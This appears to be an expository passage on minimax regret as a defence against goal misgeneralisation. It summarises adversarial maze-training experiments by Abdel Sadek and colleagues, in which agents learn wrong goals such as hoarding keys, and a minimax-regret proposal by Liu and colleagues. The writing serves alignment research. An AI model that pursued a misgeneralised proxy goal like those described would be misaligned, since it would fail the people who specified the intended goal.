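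Minimax regret judges a policy by its largest shortfall from the best available one. This excludes that mouse, whose regret is 0 in the ordinary mazes but 1 in the revealing ones, however rare they are. If the agent can see which maze it is in, a perfect policy has no regret in any maze, so the lowest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in any maze, or on average over any mixture of mazes it might meet later. If the agent cannot see everything relevant about the maze, even the best policy has some regret and the guarantee is weaker.

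Maximin would not do as well here. Suppose walls cut off the cheese in a few mazes. Every policy scores 0 in those mazes, so all policies have the same lowest score and maximin ranks good and bad ones equally. Those mazes cause no regret, because no policy could have done better.

In regret-based training, an adversary searches for mazes where the current agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the agent practises on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on random mazes in three simulated worlds, varying the share of revealing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In the first world, the cheese was in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the dish was the tempting wrong goal. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and the training mazes had few keys and many chests, so a mouse could learn to hoard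 keys.

With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds unless about 10 per cent of the mazes were revealing. In the dish world, about 1 per cent was enough. All the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent in the corner world, and some worked well below that. The strongest adversary could also edit mazes. When it used an exact calculation of the agent's regret, it prevented agents from learning the wrong goal in all three worlds, even when only 1 in 100,000 mazes was revealing.

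Designers can rarely calculate the best possible score in a maze exactly, so in practice they use the highest score the agent has ever achieved there. This fails in the key world when chests are scarce, because the agent seldom opens many of them by chance. The estimate of the best score is then too low, the regret looks small, and the adversary drops the mazes that would have taught the agent the right lesson. With this estimate, the strongest adversary did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI will make better adversaries, but in this test bad estimates misled the more flexible adversary most.

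The adversary also needs access to revealing mazes, so if training contains none, its edits must be able to create them. The reward must be correct in the mazes the adversary finds. The method therefore protects an agent from learning the wrong goal when the designers have specified the right one, but it does not help them choose between u1 and u3.

Liu and colleagues propose handling the unknown r with minimax regret, which chooses the policy whose largest regret over the possible values of r is smallest. Suppose r may be 0.5 or 0.9, and the agent can either copy the reference or adopt the earlier policy with m = 1 and D = 2. Copying guarantees a gain of 0 for both values of r. The earlier policy guarantees a gain of 0.46 if r is 0.9, but could lose 0.37 if r is 0.5. An agent that also takes the worst case over r would therefore copy. Its largest regret is 0.46 if it copies and 0.37 if it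 adopts the earlier policy, so minimax regret selects the earlier policy. Liu and colleagues leave testing the idea to future work, and it would still need reliable estimates of how far each policy has moved from the reference.
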